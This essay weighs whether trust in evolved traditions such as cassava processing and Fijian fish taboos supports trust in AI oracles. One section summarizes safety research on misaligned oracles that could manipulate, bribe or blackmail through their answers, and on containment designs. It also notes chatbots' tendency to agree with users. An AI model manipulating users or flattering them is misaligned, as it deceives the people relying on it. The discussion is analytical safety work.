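# Evolved traditions and AI oracles: does trust in one support trust in the other?

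## The argument from tradition to the AI oracle

For most of history, people have relied on practices that worked for reasons they did not know. Cooks, hunters and farmers learned recipes, taboos and rites from their elders, and the explanations they gave for them were often wrong. Philosophers, and more recently anthropologists, have argued that people often did better by following such practices than by trusting their own judgment. In the last few years, many people have begun to take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose answers they cannot check. If it was reasonable to trust traditions without understanding why they worked, it may seem reasonable to trust these systems too. Anyone deciding how much a society should rely on them has to judge whether that inference holds.

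Two terms are needed to state it. An *opaque practice* is one whose followers do not know why it works, or have the reason wrong. An *AI oracle* is an AI system that people use to answer questions and give advice, and whose answers they cannot check by their own understanding. The inference then runs:

1. People have survived for many generations by following opaque practices.
2. Following the answers of an AI oracle is also following an opaque practice.
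3. Therefore a civilization can survive while depending on an AI oracle.

The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Premise 1 has long had defenders, but the classic ones (Edmund Burke, G. K. Chesterton, Friedrich Hayek) died before AI oracles existed, and no one explicitly advocates step 3. The closest published argument is in *Intellectual Debt*, by the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022), who offers it as a warning.

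Zittrain starts with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribe modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, although its package insert says the mechanism is unknown. Aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Zittrain calls the gap between having an answer and having a theory of it "intellectual debt". He thinks the debt is often worth taking on, since only a pedant would turn down a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. He argues that machine learning extends this practice of finding answers without explanations to almost every field. He therefore accepts something close to premises 1 and 2, but he resists the conclusion for three reasons. Unexplained systems behave unpredictably in unusual situations, including ones that an attacker constructs. Their outputs feed into other systems in combinations that nobody planned. Industry and research funders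 may also lose interest in finding the missing theory. He proposes a public balance sheet that records where society relies on answers it cannot explain.

In his example, the patient who takes modafinil does not understand the drug, but it went through trials before it reached the pharmacy.

### How traditions improve without anyone understanding them

The theory behind premise 1 is *cumulative cultural evolution*, in which improvements build up over generations as people copy one another, variations arise, and some variants survive better than others. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, argues for it in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints long extracts from the relevant chapter with a commentary.

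The process needs variation, unequal success and transmission. People must do the thing in different ways, whether through error, accident or experiment. Some of those ways must leave their users better off, and that difference must affect which ways persist, or practices will change only by drift. Learners must also copy closely enough to keep what earlier generations gained, and how well they do this limits how much can accumulate. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that a society which passes on less than all of its culture eventually reaches a level where losses cancel gains, and stays there.

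Selection among practices doesn't require anyone to die. Learners can copy whoever visibly does better, which spreads good variants quickly (*payoff-biased copying*). Henrich thinks people do this largely without noticing, by attending to neighbours who are healthy, successful and prestigious. Groups with a useful practice may also outlast or absorb groups that lack it, or be imitated by them (*cultural group selection*). Either way, the practice acquires a *selection history*, a series of past rounds in which variants competed and the worse ones disappeared, sometimes along with the people who used them.

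How well the process works depends on the population. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) review models and experiments in which larger and more diverse populations innovate faster. Connection between people also helps, but only up to a point. If a population is too tightly connected, a mediocre solution can spread everywhere early on. People then refine it until it outperforms the first, crude versions of an approach that would eventually have been better.

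*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarizes an argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that machines are already changing variation, transmission and selection in cultural evolution: recommender systems alter whom people learn from, chatbots pass culture on, and some systems produce variants that no human would have tried. The paper's standard example of such a variant is "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make that move.

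An AI's output can take part in cultural evolution without having been selected by it. AlphaGo's Move 37 did go through a kind of artificial selection, because the program learned from games against itself and every game of Go ends in a win or a loss. Advice on how to raise a child or reform a pension system has no such clear measure of success.

### What an AI oracle is, and how it can go wrong

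The term "oracle" is older than today's chatbots. In the technical literature, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, as *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) defines it. Safety researchers liked the idea because it seemed to limit what a very capable AI could do. If the AI can only display answers on a screen, it can affect the world only through the person reading them.

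The weakness of the plan is that an oracle can act through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) lists manipulation, bribery and blackmail among the things an oracle might accomplish by answering, even if it were perfectly confined. The paper proposes two designs in response. In a *counterfactual oracle*, operators guarantee that the system will be shut down before anyone reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain by slanting the answer. A *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose from a short list of outputs that people already know, or strongly suspect, to be safe. The second design requires someone to vouch for the list beforehand, and it is hard to see who could do that for the advice at issue here, which is beyond anybody's understanding.

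These precautions are meant for a *misaligned* oracle, one whose trained aims differ from what its users or makers intend. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) for the point that isolating a misaligned system as an oracle gives little assurance. The same paper describes a more hopeful proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a "Scientist AI" without goals of its own, which would combine a model that generates theories with a machine that answers questions from them. It also notes that every real system has limited resources, so somebody has already made trade-offs about which users it will serve. An oracle can therefore serve a given user's interests poorly even if it has no hidden aim.

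In practice, most people encounter a looser kind of oracle. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people put personal questions to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They separated requests for the model to make a judgment ("which should I do?") from requests for help in making one. Across about 68,000 prompts from public collections, the first kind grew more common between 2023 and 2026. They found a similar trend in 140,000 prompts donated by 52 volunteers, who tended to underestimate how often they made such requests. These data don't show how often people act on the answers or how those actions turn out.

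Cheng and colleagues also compare the chatbot with the oracle at Delphi. Consulting Delphi required travel, and the advice was ambiguous. They argue that much of the benefit came from having to frame the question and then noticing one's own reaction to the reply. A chatbot is always available, gives specific and confident answers, and tends to agree with the person asking. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the human mind, adds that every answer comes with a fluent explanation, so users keep an illusion of understanding but lose the means to trace where the answer came from.

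Premise 2 holds even when the oracle explains its answers, at least for questions beyond the user's competence. The definition of opacity covers followers who have the reason wrong, and a user who cannot tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one is in much the same position as a villager with a mistaken theory of why a recipe works.

### Four reasons for deferring to tradition

Defenders of premise 1 agree that people should hesitate before discarding what they do not understand, but they disagree about why. How much of their case also applies to an AI oracle depends on the reason they give.

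Burke, in *Reflections On The Revolution In France* (1790), wrote against reformers who wanted to rebuild society from first principles. He argued that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He defended "prejudice", meaning settled opinion that people hold without having reasoned their way to it, and thought that those who looked for wisdom in it would seldom fail to find some. He valued a prejudice more the longer it had lasted and the more widely it had prevailed, taking both as evidence of its quality. He accepted change, but as repair that kept the character of existing institutions.

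One could reply that a language model is itself Burke's "general bank", since it learned from the writings of nations and of ages, and this is partly right. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* reports the view of Farrell and colleagues that large models, like markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, are technologies that reorganize what human culture has produced. But Farrell and colleagues add that the models return a lossy version of the original. Burke also trusted arrangements that people had lived under for a long time, whereas a collection of texts includes proposals that nobody ever tried. He asked for "infinite caution" both in pulling down what has served society tolerably for ages and in building it up again without models of proven usefulness. The second caution applies rather directly to a new kind of adviser.

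Chesterton's version, the one people quote most easily, appears in *The Thing* (1929), and the Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57* reproduces the passage. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy it once he comes back and can see its use. Chesterton reasons that fences do not grow, so somebody put this one up and presumably had a reason.

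So Chesterton relies on a purpose that some past person had in mind, and he expects the inquirer to be able to find out what it was. Once the purpose is known, he is willing to hear that it was a bad one or no longer applies. His rule therefore gives little support for relying permanently on things nobody understands. If anything, it counts against acting on an oracle's advice when nobody can follow its reasons. If such an oracle recommends removing a fence, the person who receives the recommendation still does not see the fence's use, so by Chesterton's rule the fence should stay.

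Hayek argued in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that the moral rules behind market exchange spread without anyone planning it, even though people disliked them, didn't understand them and couldn't prove them valid. The rules spread because the groups that followed them grew in numbers and wealth more than other groups did. Chance changes in rules and competition between groups had something of the same effect as an experiment, though nobody intended one. On this view, a rule is trustworthy because it beat rival rules in a competition over results.

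Hayek's admirers sometimes leave out how carefully he qualified his defence of evolved rules. He says it would be wrong to infer that such rules always help the people who follow them, partly because rulers have so often interfered by force, and he wants economic analysis to show how a given rule works. He denies that survival makes a thing good, citing cockroaches. He thinks the fact that a rule evolved shifts the burden of proof onto the reformer. He also holds that competition has to continue even to preserve what it has already achieved. The legal scholar Todd Zywicki argues that Hayek never made fully clear at what level selection happens, or whether better rules spread because outsiders choose to adopt them or by some other route. Without a definite mechanism, it is hard to say what an AI adviser would need in order to have an equivalent one.

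Henrich studies *causal opacity*, in which people follow a procedure without being able to work out what each step is for. His main example is the Amazonian peoples who detoxify bitter cassava over several days. When harm takes years to appear, someone who drops a tedious step will see no ill effect and conclude that the step was useless. Henrich argues that under these conditions, natural selection favoured people who trusted inherited practices over their own intuition and experience. He also suggests that understanding a practice can do harm. Naskapi hunters in Labrador chose where to look for caribou by reading the cracks in a heated shoulder blade. Henrich hypothesizes that the cracks roughly randomized the hunters' choices and so kept them from returning to places the caribou had learned to avoid. Hunters who realized that the cracks could not show where the caribou were would probably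 have dropped the ritual and lost this benefit.

The Naskapi case is the closest precedent in this literature for the AI oracle, in that people put a question to an opaque source and act on the reply. But the bone held no information about caribou. If Henrich is right, the value lay in the habit of consulting it, so no single reading needed to be correct. Hunters had established that habit over a long time in one kind of hunting.

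Henrich's account also explains why people are so ready to defer. In experiments, children and adults copy pointless steps along with useful ones, especially when the person they copy is older or more prestigious. This readiness helped our ancestors when the people they copied had visibly done well in the same surroundings. Our readiness to trust a new source of advice that merely sounds authoritative is not evidence that the source is reliable.

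### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Step 3 of the argument can mean two things. The weak conclusion is that a society may follow advice it cannot explain and come to no harm. The strong conclusion is that the society may rely on the particular oracle it is offered.

The weak conclusion is true. Modafinil alone would establish it, and the traditions add many more cases. It is also useful, because it rules out the view that nobody should ever act on an AI system's answer without following the reasoning. John Stuart Mill would still object. The commentary from the University of Notre Dame cites his complaint that a person who follows a tradition without knowing why holds "a dead dogma, not a living truth". But his objection is mainly about how a rational being ought to live, and one can accept it fully and still agree that following the tradition keeps the person alive.

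The strong conclusion does not follow. On Hayek's and Henrich's accounts, people survived by following practices that were opaque and had also come through selection, and the practices worked because of the selection, not the opacity. Premise 2 shows only that the oracle is opaque too. A practice that nobody understands may have a high chance of working if it has beaten its rivals over many generations. But the history of traditions gives no estimate of the chance that a practice works given only that nobody understands it, because most of the failures have disappeared. The strong conclusion needs a further premise, that whatever made the traditions reliable is also present in the oracle, or that something else makes the oracle reliable.

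A defender may respond by stipulating that the oracle's answers are correct. Following them would then be safe, at least if people carry them out properly, but that conclusion would rest on the stipulation alone, with no support from tradition. It would also leave open the practical problem of how people who cannot check an answer would come to know that it is correct.

Premise 2 also leaves unclear what counts as the practice. A recipe is one procedure that people repeat thousands of times, and each repetition tests the same thing. An oracle gives a new answer to each new question. If the practice is "consult this system and do what it recommends", it is at most a few years old, and it changes whenever the developer replaces the model. If each answer is a separate practice, most answers have no history.

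*Survivability* here means whether a civilization that depends on an oracle's answers can persist, and can recover when an answer is wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how societies might lose control to AI by small steps, explains that bad traditions did only limited damage in the past because cultural patterns depended on human hosts, and a pattern that badly undermined its community tended to vanish when that community lost out to others. This protected humankind as a whole, so it is true that people have survived by opaque practices, but many individual peoples did not. A civilization that takes its advice from one oracle is in the position of a single people. If every society consults the same oracle, there may be no others left to take over from one that fails.

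None of this proves that an AI oracle is unreliable. A drug has no ancestral record either, and clinical trials stand in for one. The strong conclusion needs evidence of its own, and someone judging a particular oracle can look for it by asking the following, of the tradition and of the machine alike:

1. Was it tested? Variants must have competed in actual use, with the worse ones dropping out.
2. How hard was the test? A practice can last because it works, because it does little harm, or because its followers were lucky.
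3. In whose interest did it come out? Selection favours whatever spreads, and a rule may spread because it suits the people able to enforce it. An oracle's answers may likewise suit its maker.
4. Was it tested for this place? Success in one climate, economy or kind of question may not carry over to another.
5. At what speed do things change? If advice spreads faster than its harm becomes visible, nobody can drop the bad variants in time.
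6. Can testing be added later? Where an oracle has no selection history, a record of its performance in use might supply one, or people might try its recommendations in a few places before extending them.

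## Checking that a tradition works without being understood

A case supports the first premise only if the practice works and its followers don't understand why. Crediting selection with the result also requires some evidence that rival versions of the practice competed. The standard examples meet these conditions to different degrees, and the most famous, bitter cassava, is more complicated than the usual account suggests.

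### Bitter cassava

Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root from South America. More than 600 million people rely on it as their main food, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Konzo in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (2016). The bitter varieties contain a lot of linamarin, a sugar compound that releases cyanide when it breaks down. In an undamaged root, linamarin is separate from the enzyme that breaks it down, but damage to the cells brings the two together.

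*Epistemic Hell* (rogersbacon, 2024) reprints Henrich's description of the method used by the Tukanoans, who live in the Colombian Amazon. The chemical explanations in the list below are modern additions that no Tukanoan cook needs.

1. Scrape and grate the roots. This bursts the cells, and the enzyme starts to release the cyanide.
2. Wash the pulp and separate it into fibre, starch and liquid. Much of the poison leaves with the liquid.
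3. Boil the liquid, which drives off the cyanide and leaves a drink.
4. Let the fibre and starch stand for two more days, while the remaining cyanide escapes.
5. Bake the fibre and starch, and eat them.

Henrich reports no sign of long-term cyanide poisoning among the peoples of the Americas whose staple has been bitter cassava for millennia.

In the passages that Slate Star Codex quotes, Henrich says this work takes about a quarter of a Tukanoan woman's day, so cooks have a reason to look for shortcuts. The obvious one is to only boil the roots. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea that a large dose of cyanide causes, but it leaves enough cyanide in a bitter root to cause goitre and nerve damage over the years. A cook who judged the roots by taste would think boiling had made them safe. She couldn't learn otherwise from her neighbours, because hardly anyone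 falls ill where everyone follows the full method.

### What happened when the crop reached Africa

The usual account is that the Portuguese took cassava to Africa without the method for processing it. Henrich adds that some African groups have since developed effective methods of their own, which are spreading slowly. Some people still eat cassava that contains too much cyanide, which can cause konzo, a disease that stiffens and weakens both legs. It comes on suddenly, then gets neither worse nor better.

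Banea, Bradbury and colleagues counted 144 cases of konzo among 4,588 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with rates between 2.0% and 5.2% (*Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC*). *Neuroepidemiology of konzo* reports 55 cases among 2,723 people in another affected area of the country, or 2%. Researchers visited both places because people there had konzo. Fewer than ten countries have recorded the disease, so most Africans who eat cassava don't get it.

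Global Health NOW's *Bitter Harvest* (2016) recounts that Belgian officials described konzo in the 1930s, but nobody could explain it for the next 50 years. In 1983, during a drought in Mozambique, nuns at a mission wrote to a doctor, Hans Rosling, that more and more people could no longer walk. Rosling ruled out viruses and chemical weapons, then noticed that the patients came from groups with only bitter cassava to eat. Their urine contained thiocyanate, which the body makes from cyanide, and their flour held three times the usual amount of cyanide.

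This history supports Henrich's claim about opacity, though for a slightly different reason than his. He stresses that the harm comes slowly, but the harm of konzo is sudden and obvious, and people still could not trace it to their food. Even after Rosling's discovery, a 1996 outbreak in the Kahemba zone was first reported as polio (*Konzo outbreak, in the south-west of the Democratic Republic of Congo, 1996*, 2002).

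In the same outbreak, investigators found 237 people with konzo, 101 of whom had fallen ill in 1996 alone. But villagers had processed their cassava in the same way throughout, and in every village, so a lapse in processing could not account for the jump, which the investigators did not fully explain. Diet probably matters a good deal. The body needs sulfur from protein to turn cyanide into thiocyanate, and konzo tends to strike people who eat little protein, often during drought or war. Poor processing is therefore one of several causes, and comparing healthy Amazonians with sick Congolese does not isolate its effect.

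### The critics' case

In *Reason isn't magic*, which he also posted on the forum LessWrong as Benquo (2019), Hoffman objects to using cassava as a warning against reasoning. He doubts that African growers ended up worse off on the whole, because simpler processing freed a great deal of labour and the crop fed people where and when other crops failed. He asks whether anyone has weighed the hours saved against the harm from cyanide. He also thinks the story compares change with no change, rather than reason with tradition. The growers were ordinary people trying to get by, and the story compares what may have been a day's thought with centuries of trial and error. He adds that people tell this story because it is a case where reasoning has special trouble noticing the harm.

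The labour point has some force, given Henrich's own figure of a quarter of the day. But Hoffman doesn't attempt the calculation he asks for, and in Banea's six villages about 3% of people had a permanent disability. It isn't obvious how much saved time would make up for that. Hoffman's complaint about the choice of example is harder to answer. Cassava can show that a practice may contain more than its users know, but not how often this happens, since Henrich chose it because it was striking.

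In the longest comment under Benquo's post, a user called DirectedEvolution questions whether finding the method required blind selection. Badly prepared cassava can make people ill within four to six hours, so early growers had plenty of warning. The commenter thinks these growers observed, experimented and kept what worked, and that later generations inherited the method without all the reasons. The commenter also suggests, as pure conjecture, that Amazonian peoples may have evolved a greater tolerance for cyanide.

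Cooks who quickly fell ill would learn to remove enough poison to avoid vomiting, but they would not learn about the poison that remained, which Henrich's argument depends on. According to figures the commenter quotes, soaking the roots for four hours has no effect, 18 to 24 hours can halve the cyanide, and several days can cut it more than sixfold. Someone who soaked roots just long enough to avoid feeling sick could still be eating a good deal of cyanide.

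If DirectedEvolution is right that the method's inventors worked deliberately, the first premise still holds, because it requires only that present followers lack the explanation. But part of the method's reliability would then have come from people who changed a step and watched what happened. That weakens the comparison with an AI oracle, since a user who merely accepts the oracle's answer makes no such observations.

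Another criticism concerns what African growers know. In Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution*, a commenter called Quixote imagines how a co-worker from east-central Africa would reply to Henrich. He thinks the co-worker would say that everyone there knows cassava can make you sick. People plant it where children and goats won't eat it, often in swampy ground they would have fenced off anyway, and harvest it as a main food only when better crops fail. Quixote thinks these habits deal with much of the problem.

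This is second-hand testimony about one country, so it proves little about the continent. If it is accurate, growers have a practice of their own that suits normal years. It would offer less protection in a famine, when people fall back on the reserve crop and eat little else, as Rosling's patients did.

### Wheels and bows

The history of cassava is too complicated to show whether people can improve a technique over generations without understanding it. Maxime Derex, a researcher in cultural evolution, and his colleagues tested this directly in an experiment described in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. They gave French university students a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a movable weight, and asked them to make it roll as fast as possible down a one-metre track. Each student had five tries and earned more for a faster wheel. The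 students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their scores.

The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and on where its centre of mass starts. Weights close to the axle lower the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up more easily. A lopsided arrangement can also help if the centre of mass starts high enough to give the wheel a good initial push. After their five tries, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

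The wheels' average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so the later students closed more than two-thirds of the remaining gap. Average scores on the prediction test were essentially unchanged, at 4.60 out of ten in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, so the students' understanding of the wheels had not improved.

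In a second set of 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for their successor. Wheel speeds improved at a similar rate to the first set. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, 18 something irrelevant, and only six one that covered both factors. Those who inherited the inertia theory built compact, balanced wheels and did better on the questions about inertia, but worse on the questions about the centre of mass. The centre-of-mass theory had the opposite effect. A partial theory apparently led students to stop trying the arrangements that would have taught them about the other factor.

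In this experiment the gains and losses cancelled out, because there were only two factors. Derex and his colleagues expect a partial theory to do more harm when there are many factors. An AI oracle that gives a fluent but incomplete explanation with each answer might narrow its users' experiments in the same way, though the wheel study did not test that.

Olivier Morin, who studies cultural transmission at a Max Planck institute in Jena, called the experiment flawlessly executed but disputed what it implies. He said that people have some causal understanding, even if it is imperfect. The students did not tinker at random, since they avoided arrangements that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. Derex's team agrees that the students had useful intuitions, which must have sped up the improvement, and that the roles of intelligence and culture probably lie on a continuum. Robert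 Boyd, a member of the team, still thinks the evidence favours culture. He points to an earlier computer experiment in which participants built virtual totem poles. As the task became more complicated, people who could learn from others had a greater advantage over people who worked alone.

The first premise requires only that a technique can improve faster than people's understanding of it, as happened in this experiment, so it doesn't depend on Boyd winning that argument. But the quality of the feedback limits how far the result applies. Each student got an exact, truthful score within seconds of each try and could discard a bad arrangement at once. A cassava cook gets no such feedback, and neither does someone who asks an oracle how to raise a child.

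Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood studied the question among the Hadza of Tanzania, foragers who make the traditional bows they depend on for hunting. *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes interviews with 64 bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. The researchers asked them to predict the effects of small changes to a bow and compared their answers with engineers' findings. According to GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, the questions covered draw weight (the force needed to pull the string back) and brace height (the gap between the string and the bow when nobody is pulling).

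The Hadza bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. Men became better at making bows as they aged, but their causal knowledge did not increase, and the researchers found no link between that knowledge and skill. In Space War's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, Harris says that complete causal understanding is unnecessary, but that some key parts of the technology were more likely to go with causal knowledge. So the practice is partly opaque to the people who follow it. Interviews may also underrate what a craftsman knows, since he may be able to feel that a stave is wrong without being able to answer a question about it. They also can't show what the people who first developed the design understood.

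### Fish taboos in Fiji

The best field evidence for a protective practice comes from Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people get most of their protein from reef fish. Some of the larger species accumulate ciguatera toxins, which can make an adult ill for weeks, harm a foetus or pass into breast milk. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, asked a random sample of 60 adults in three villages about past illnesses, and 58% reported at least one episode of fish poisoning.

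They then asked mothers in these villages which of 17 foods were taboo during pregnancy and breastfeeding. Over 87% said that the poisonous species (moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle) were taboo in pregnancy, while fewer than 5% said so of staples such as yams and cassava. Far fewer mothers said that shark and turtle, the two least toxic of the five, were taboo during breastfeeding, when a mother needs more food. People in these villages eat all five species at other times and prize turtle and moray eel, so a general dislike can't explain the pattern.

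To find out whether the taboos reduce poisoning, Henrich and Henrich took detailed histories from 75 women covering 269 pregnancies, and compared each woman's poisoning rate across periods of her life.

| Period of a woman's life | Fish poisonings per year |
|---|---|
| Adult, neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7% |
| Pregnant | 4.3% |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% |

Both differences are larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 30% in pregnancy and 60% in breastfeeding. The 30% figure matches the result for the last 28 weeks of pregnancy. That comparison is more careful because it excludes the first months, when morning sickness puts many women off all fish.

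Henrich and Henrich say this does not prove that the taboos caused the reduction. They wanted to compare women who kept the taboos with women who didn't, but nearly everyone kept them. Something else about pregnancy may have protected the women, although breastfeeding mothers reported craving fish. The 4.3% rate also represents only about nine poisonings among 75 women, who averaged 2.7 years of pregnancy each and reported the poisonings from memory. The close fit between the taboos and the toxic species is more convincing than the rates.

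When asked how they learned the taboos, most women in the study named their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a quarter named "wise women", who are respected for their knowledge of medicine and birth, and under 5% mentioned any direct experience. Henrich and Henrich would expect this pattern if learners mostly copy their families and correct the occasional error by copying someone more successful. An anthropologist recorded similar taboos at the other end of the Fijian islands in the 1930s, so they have lasted for some time. But nobody observed rival taboos competing, so the selection history is an inference from the taboos' good fit and from the way people learn them.

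It is less certain that the practice is opaque to the women who follow it. Fijian women have told researchers that a mother who eats shark will have a baby with rough skin. DirectedEvolution suggests that this may be a story for the young that adults don't take literally, like telling children their faces will stick if they pull them. If so, some of the women may know that shark meat is bad for the baby.

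The villages also have taboos that do no apparent good. Between 13% and 37% of women avoided octopus, freshwater eel, porcupine fish, land meat or spices in pregnancy. Freshwater eels aren't toxic, but villagers see them as similar to moray eels, and Henrich and Henrich think women who had heard conflicting advice extended the moray taboo to them. Villagers may be suspicious of octopus because it is hard to classify. When asked what kind of animal it was, 44% called it a fish and 39% put it in another category. The villagers had learned useful and useless taboos in the same way, and a woman could not tell from following a taboo which kind it was.

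### Practices that last without working

Divination has persisted in most societies, perhaps all, though it generally fails at what people want from it. *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) argues that people consult diviners chiefly to get accurate information, and that other explanations, such as calming nerves or settling disputes, only make sense if people already believe the answers. Hong and Henrich did four months of fieldwork among the Yi and the Wa, two farming peoples in southwestern China. Of the 76 villagers they interviewed, 96% thought some diviners were better than others. When they asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works, the average answer was 64% of the time, and 9% said never.

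These people do check. A sick Yi person may go to a diviner who reads the bubbles around an egg yolk in water and names an animal to sacrifice. If the client doubts the advice, a second diviner burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks to see whether that sacrifice will work. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client repeats the procedure until a favourable sign appears. The check feels rigorous, but it always ends in approval, and neither diviner's reading is connected to the illness.

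Hong and Henrich built a formal model of how people come to overrate such methods and identified three causes. People may start with a strong belief that the method works. They hear more about successes because failures are underreported. They also see neighbours consulting a diviner and infer that the neighbours believe in him, when some are only trying him in case it works. All three could inflate the reputation of an AI oracle. In an office where everybody uses the same chatbot, very few people may ever have checked whether its advice was good.

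The mistake can be dangerous. Local doctors told Hong and Henrich that patients who try traditional healing first often reach hospital late, for instance after appendicitis has become acute. The Yi read cracks in a shoulder blade, as the Naskapi hunters did. Henrich suggests that the Naskapi ritual usefully randomized their hunting. He may be right, but people can easily think of a hidden benefit for almost any ritual after the fact. A commenter quoted by Slate Star Codex offers a less flattering account of tradition, in which people invent many wasteful rituals, one of which happens to remove the poison from food. On this account, groups without that ritual die out, and the harmless rituals carry on.

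Some customs last even though they are harmful. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued in *Sick Societies* (1992) that traditional societies can keep customs that damage their members' health and happiness, and that his colleagues had been too quick to assume these customs had a hidden function. The Fore of Papua New Guinea, for example, used to eat their dead relatives at funerals, which spread kuru, a fatal brain disease. Years or even decades could pass between a funeral and the first symptoms, and the Fore blamed sorcery. Henrich argues that delayed harm can make a useful step in cassava processing look pointless, but it can also make a deadly custom look safe. New beliefs can do great damage too, as the Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856–57 showed.

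### Signs that a practice was tested

The first premise is true of some practices and false of others that their followers trusted just as much. Someone who doesn't know how a practice works can still look for signs that it was really tested.

- The practice fits the danger closely. The Fijian taboos cover the poisonous species and leave the staples alone. This counts for most when somebody has measured the danger separately, as toxicologists had for these fish, because otherwise it is too easy to make up a danger that suits the practice.
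- People have used different versions and got different results. The wheel experiment had this by design. Cassava has it to some extent, although the communities that differ in processing also differ in diet. In Fiji nearly everyone keeps the main taboos, which is why Henrich and Henrich could not settle whether they work.
- The result comes from outside the practice. The students had a clock, whereas the Yi check one diviner with another. A person who checks one chatbot's advice by asking a second chatbot should worry about the resemblance, especially if both systems learned from much the same text.
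- The practice could have failed. A procedure that people repeat until it gives the answer they need has passed no test, however many times they have carried it out.
- Followers would have dropped it if they could. A ritual that costs nothing can last for ever without doing any good, while a method that takes a quarter of the day has to compete with everything else a cook might do. This sign is weak by itself, since the Yi also pay for their sacrifices in chickens and pigs.
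- Nobody gains by enforcing it. Where a food taboo leaves the best meat to the elders who uphold it, its survival may say more about the elders than about the meat.

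## Estimating how much survival proves

A practice that shows most of these signs has probably survived some kind of test, but tests differ in strength. Five centuries of use may be good evidence for a practice or almost none, depending on how likely a bad practice would have been to last as long.

### Putting numbers on survival

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the earlier odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

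Suppose a helpful practice has a 0.98 chance of lasting through each generation and a harmful one has a 0.90 chance. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates. Over twenty generations, or about 500 years, the helpful practice has a 67% chance of lasting and the harmful one a 12% chance. The likelihood ratio is (0.98 / 0.90)²⁰, or about 5.5. For someone who first thought the practice equally likely to be helpful or harmful, its survival should raise the probability that it is helpful from 50% to about 85%. For a sceptic who started at 10%, it should raise the probability to about 38%.

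A practice with no history, such as an answer an oracle composed this morning, has been through zero generations, and the same ratio raised to the power of zero is 1. The answer may be excellent advice, but its survival is no evidence of that.

The result depends heavily on how much damage the bad practice does. If the practice is so destructive that it has only a 0.5 chance of lasting each generation, three generations are enough for a ratio of 7.5. If it does mild harm and has a 0.97 chance, twenty generations give a ratio of only 1.2, and reaching 5.5 would take about 166 generations, or more than 4,000 years. Long survival is therefore good evidence that a practice isn't disastrous, but only weakly suggests that it does no slow or moderate harm.

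The calculation also counts every generation as a new test of the same thing. But twenty generations of good harvests are very little evidence of how a practice performs in a famine, as the history of cassava in Africa suggests.

Practices that make no difference complicate matters further, because a harmless ritual may last just as well as a helpful one. Imagine a people who start with 100 practices, most of them neutral:

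| Kind of practice | Number at the start | Chance of lasting each generation | Expected number after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 10 | 0.98 | 7 |
| Neutral | 60 | 0.98 | 40 |
| Harmful | 30 | 0.90 | 4 |

The harmful share falls from 30% to about 7%, but the helpful share rises only from 10% to about 13%. Roughly four out of five surviving practices neither help nor harm, like the Fijian taboo on octopus. Burke was right that long use counts in favour of a custom, but on these figures it is mainly evidence that the custom isn't harmful. Showing that a custom does good takes other evidence, such as the close match between the main Fijian taboos and the poisonous fish.

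A practice may stay almost unchanged for thousands of years for reasons other than its merits. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* models neutral cultural traits in a population whose local groups often die out. In the model, frequent extinctions slowed cultural change about as much as very accurate copying would. The paper applies this to the Middle Palaeolithic, when toolmaking styles stayed much the same for very long periods. Archaeologists have suspected that the makers had little capacity for innovation or conformed strongly. The model offers another explanation, that their groups were small and fragile. Many new ideas presumably disappeared with the few people who knew them.

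### How quickly better variants spread

Similar arithmetic gives an estimate of how quickly a better variant displaces a worse one. Suppose the people who use the better variant leave 5% more successors in each generation, which is not a small advantage. The ratio of users to non-users then grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation. For users to go from 1% of the population to 99%, the ratio must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.05, or about 190 generations. At 25 years a generation, that is nearly 5,000 years.

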